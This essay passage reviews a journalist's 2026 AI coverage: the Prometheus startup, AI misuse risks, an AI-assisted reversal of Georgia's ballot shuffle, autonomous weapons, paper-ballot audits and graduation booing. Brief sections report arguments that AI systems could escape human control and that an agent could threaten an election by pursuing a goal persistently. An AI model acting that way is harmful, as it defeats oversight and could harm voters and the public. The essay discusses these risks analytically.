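The first reports on Prometheus, summarized by SiliconANGLE (2025), said it had about 100 staff, including AI researchers from OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind. That could describe almost any well-funded AI company. Heilweil's findings fit more closely with Prometheus's claim that it is building AI for engineers. The biotech recruits are harder to explain, but Bajaj co-founded Alphabet's health company Verily and launched an AI drug discovery business, so some may have come through those connections.

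Prometheus had about 250 employees by November 2026, so 130 is roughly half. The sample is large but not random, because people with detailed public profiles are the easiest to find. Suppose, hypothetically, that 26 of the 130 (20 percent) came from aerospace. The share for the whole company could then range from about 10 percent (26/250), if none of the other 120 did, to about 58 percent (146/250), if all of them did. Neither extreme is likely, but people who have done classified defense work may well say less about themselves online, in which case the sample would understate their number.

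Bezos and Bajaj said almost nothing in public about the company until June 2026, when it raised $12 billion from investors including JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs and BlackRock, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Bezos's Prometheus raises $12B at $41B valuation*. According to Axios' *Prometheus, Jeff Bezos' AI startup, is now worth $41 billion* (2026), they said they were building an "artificial general engineer", by which they meant tools that speed up design and prototyping. The company was not making robots or automating factories, though Bezos acknowledged that customers could use the tools to design both. As an example, the founders said a manufacturer could need ten years to add 10 percent more thrust to an existing jet engine. They hoped to make the cycle of designing and building at least ten times faster.

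On November 17, the day before Heilweil's story appeared, the two men made a bolder claim at a conference in Menlo Park. They said their system could design an analog chip, a radio device or a valve within 12 hours, a job they said takes 10 to 20 engineers six to nine months. *估值410亿美元，贝佐斯打造“物理世界的OpenAI”* (宇航猿, 2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet GeekPark, reports the claim. A valve is much simpler than a jet engine, and somebody still has to make the part and test it. Blue Origin was trying the tools on two projects, but Bezos owns the company, so it is a poor judge of whether they work.

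The employees' backgrounds don't answer that question either. A company that hires aerospace engineers is probably serious about aerospace, but it would hire them whether or not its product worked. Backgrounds are even less informative about safety. A former defense engineer may now be designing commercial chips, and a list of previous employers doesn't show who tests the system for dangerous uses or whether Prometheus would refuse a customer who wanted help with a weapon.

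### Dangers that do not need superintelligence

Heilweil addressed AI's dangers directly on October 5, 2026, in "AI doesn't need to be superintelligent to be dangerous". Superintelligence, hypothetical AI far more capable than humans at nearly all mental work, had been in the news for a month. On September 8 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then put the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) covers both episodes. Franzen worried instead that some people would use AI to oppress and kill others.

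Heilweil's thesis was close to Franzen's. She argued that today's models already lower the barriers to fraud, cyberattacks, manipulation and weapons development. These are misuse risks, in which people deliberately use AI to do harm. A few weeks earlier, Lingenfelter (2026) had written in *The Threat Does Not Need to Be Superintelligent* that criminals already have their motives, and that AI gives them skill and labor that used to require specialists or a team.

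A scam that brings in $1,000 is not worth attempting if it takes $5,000 of a specialist's time. If AI cuts that cost to $100, the same scam becomes profitable. Lingenfelter concluded that people should watch how cheap and accessible harmful capabilities have become, and that human intelligence is the wrong threshold to measure AI against.

A case from Georgia shows the effect of a lower barrier. The state's ballot scanners shuffle their electronic records so that nobody can tell who cast which ballot, but the shuffle follows a formula, and researchers showed in 2022 that it could be reversed. Max Springer of Princeton University, who is not a security researcher, reversed it within a few hours using AI tools and public records. He recovered the order of 1.5 million ballots from the May 2026 primary, 98.9 percent of those cast in person, as he wrote in the Center for Information Technology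 Policy's *An Algorithmic Failure Beneath the Secret Ballot* (2026). Anyone with a record of when a person voted can use that order to work out how that person voted.

In *The secret ballot has been an article of faith in US elections*, Brumback (2026) reports that J. Alex Halderman, one of the researchers who exposed the flaw, called this a wake-up call because AI can now "do all of the technical work for you". Specialists had already found and published the weakness, and AI helped a newcomer use it. But Springer is not a typical amateur, and one success is not enough to tell how often less capable people try the same thing and fail.

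Some researchers think that a focus on misuse misses the worst danger, which is that people could lose control of more capable systems. David Krueger made this case in a commentary for Fortune (2026). He wrote that developers "grow" these systems through something like trial and error rather than programming them, so they cannot build in unbreakable rules. Tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. If Krueger is right, keeping AI away from criminals would not be enough, because a system could do great harm that nobody intended.

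Many people in the industry share some of this concern. According to The New York Times' *When AI goes rogue* (2026), more than 1,300 people who work for AI developers, including Meta, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, signed an open letter in July 2026. They asked the US government to support an international effort to "deliberately pace" the most advanced AI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks the world is much closer to real danger than it was in 2023. But in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he also acknowledged that AI might advance more slowly than he expects and that some of the risks might never appear.

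The computer scientist Cal Newport (2026) argued in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that AI companies have no idea how to build superintelligence and are many innovations away from it. He called the companies' hope that their models will design better versions of themselves a trope from the 1960s. He is too confident. If researchers understand today's systems as poorly as Krueger believes, nobody can count the missing innovations or easily defend a precise estimate of the chance of extinction.

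Heilweil's thesis does not depend on who wins that argument. A stronger objection to it is that AI gives wrongdoers less help than people fear. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal without escaping human control. They would put most defenses against misuse outside the model. A model can't distinguish a marketer's request for a persuasive email from a thief's, but a spam filter can still catch the email.

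That is a sensible point about where to put defenses, and it is compatible with what Heilweil argued. Lower barriers mean only that some attacks have become easier, as in the Georgia case. Finding out whether total harm has risen would require counts of actual crimes and some way to tell which ones AI made possible.

### An advocate's view of AI weapons

Heilweil also covered human control in "Elizabeth Minor wants humans to stay in control of AI weapons", an interview published on June 18, 2026. Minor is head of policy at Stop Killer Robots, a campaign against weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. She wants international rules to limit such weapons before they become normal in war. This problem differs from that of a criminal using a chatbot to develop a weapon because the users would mostly be governments acting openly.

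The headline rightly attributes the view to Minor. Heilweil's choice to interview an advocate suggests that she finds the position worth hearing, but not that she supports a treaty. The same caution applies to an interview with David Paffenholz that she published in July under the headline "The cover letter is officially dead". Paffenholz runs Juicebox, an AI recruitment platform, and so has a commercial interest in how people look for jobs.

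Minor's position has powerful opponents. In November 2026 countries met in Geneva for a United Nations conference on conventional weapons held every five years. Supporters of controls called it the last best chance to agree on rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel resisted making any of them legally binding, according to NPR's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026). Their resistance matters more than the number of countries in favor, because a treaty does little if the states most likely to build the weapons don't join.

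### The case for paper ballots

AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, blur the line between misuse and loss of control. Odum (2026), in *Where do elections fit in the AI apocalypse?*, argued that an agent could threaten an election without wanting anything, needing only a goal, some autonomy and persistence. Heilweil took up the same concern on November 2, 2026, the day before the US midterm elections, in "In the age of AI, paper ballots are more important than ever". She called paper a crucial safeguard against digital manipulation.

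The reasoning is straightforward. An attacker who breaks into a scanner can change its count but not the marks on the paper, so officials can look at the paper and catch the error. They do not need to look at all of it. Suppose a hacked scanner misreports 1 percent of ballots, and officials draw 300 at random and compare each one with its electronic record. The chance that they miss every error is

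0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05,

so they would find at least one about 95 percent of the time. A larger sample would catch a smaller fraction.

Most Americans already have this protection. Norden (2024), in *Some Good News for Donald Trump*, estimated that voters would cast around 98 percent of ballots on paper in that year's general election. Heilweil's argument is therefore mainly a reason to keep paper ballots and check them, since a ballot that nobody examines protects very little. The ballot also has to record the voter's choices correctly. Georgia's voters choose on touchscreens that print the ballot, so they need to read the printout before they put it in the scanner.

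Springer's work shows another limit of paper ballots, which did nothing to keep votes secret in Georgia. The flaw does not let anyone change votes, as Brumback noted, but it could let an employer or a relative learn how somebody voted. Many other places with the same equipment have installed a software update that fixes the flaw. Georgia officials said they had taken steps to reduce the harm, but some election security advocates considered them inadequate. Electronic records of individual ballots help outsiders check a count, but they also made Springer's reconstruction possible. Paper ballots also do not protect voters from being misled by a chatbot before the election.

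### Students who booed, and an argument about Demi Moore

In May 2026 Heilweil wrote two essays about how people argue over AI. The first, on May 13, followed a backlash against the actress Demi Moore's remarks about AI at the Cannes film festival. Heilweil thought the debate was missing the point, and that the reaction showed how conversations about AI keep turning into shallow tribalism between people for and against the technology.

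"The students booing AI aren't Luddites" came out six days later. The Luddites were English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s, and the word now describes people who oppose technology in general. Heilweil wrote that graduation speakers were presenting AI as the defining challenge and opportunity of a generation, and that many students seemed tired of hearing it.

The booing apparently began at the University of Central Florida, where Gloria Caulfield, a real estate executive, told graduates that AI would be the next industrial revolution. Pahwa (2026), in *Stufi di sentir parlare di intelligenza artificiale*, an Italian translation of a Slate article, linked the booing to student debt and a stagnant job market. Schlott (2026), in *Scaring college kids about AI coming for their jobs*, counted at least 25 graduating classes that heard speeches about AI that season.

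Some of the events on those stages support Heilweil. At Grand Valley State University, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak told graduates that they all had AI, "actual intelligence", and thousands of them cheered, according to Mantella's *Graduates cheered Steve Wozniak’s affirmation of humans over AI. Leaders, pay attention* (2026). But a student who cheered that line could still use ChatGPT.

The reaction of students at Harvard is harder to fit into her account. *Ronny Chieng says what everyone’s thinking about AI at Harvard* (General, 2026) reports that the comedian got loud applause there, a couple of weeks after her essay, when he told students that their generation's mission was to "destroy AI". Schlott saw a similar pattern across the country, with students booing speakers who praised AI and cheering those who attacked it. That looks more like hostility than boredom, although some of the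 applause for Chieng may have been for his humor.

Booing is poor evidence of what a crowd thinks. Graduates may boo because they fear for their jobs, object to the technology or want the speech to end, and those who like AI have no particular reason to interrupt. Heilweil's explanation is plausible for many students, but it would take a survey to find out how many. Brad Smith, the Microsoft president who had declined to sell facial recognition to police in 2020, thought the industry should treat the booing as a wake-up call, according to TechSpot's *Microsoft president says AI backlash at graduation events should be wake-up call*.

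Later that May, Heilweil interviewed Tarika Barrett, the chief executive of Girls Who Code, who said that skepticism about AI can be a strength. Heilweil's own work is also hard to classify as for or against AI. Authory lists practical guides to using AI that she published within weeks of her articles on misuse and paper ballots, including "6 ways to use AI to actually make you smarter" and advice on shopping with a chatbot without sharing credit card details.
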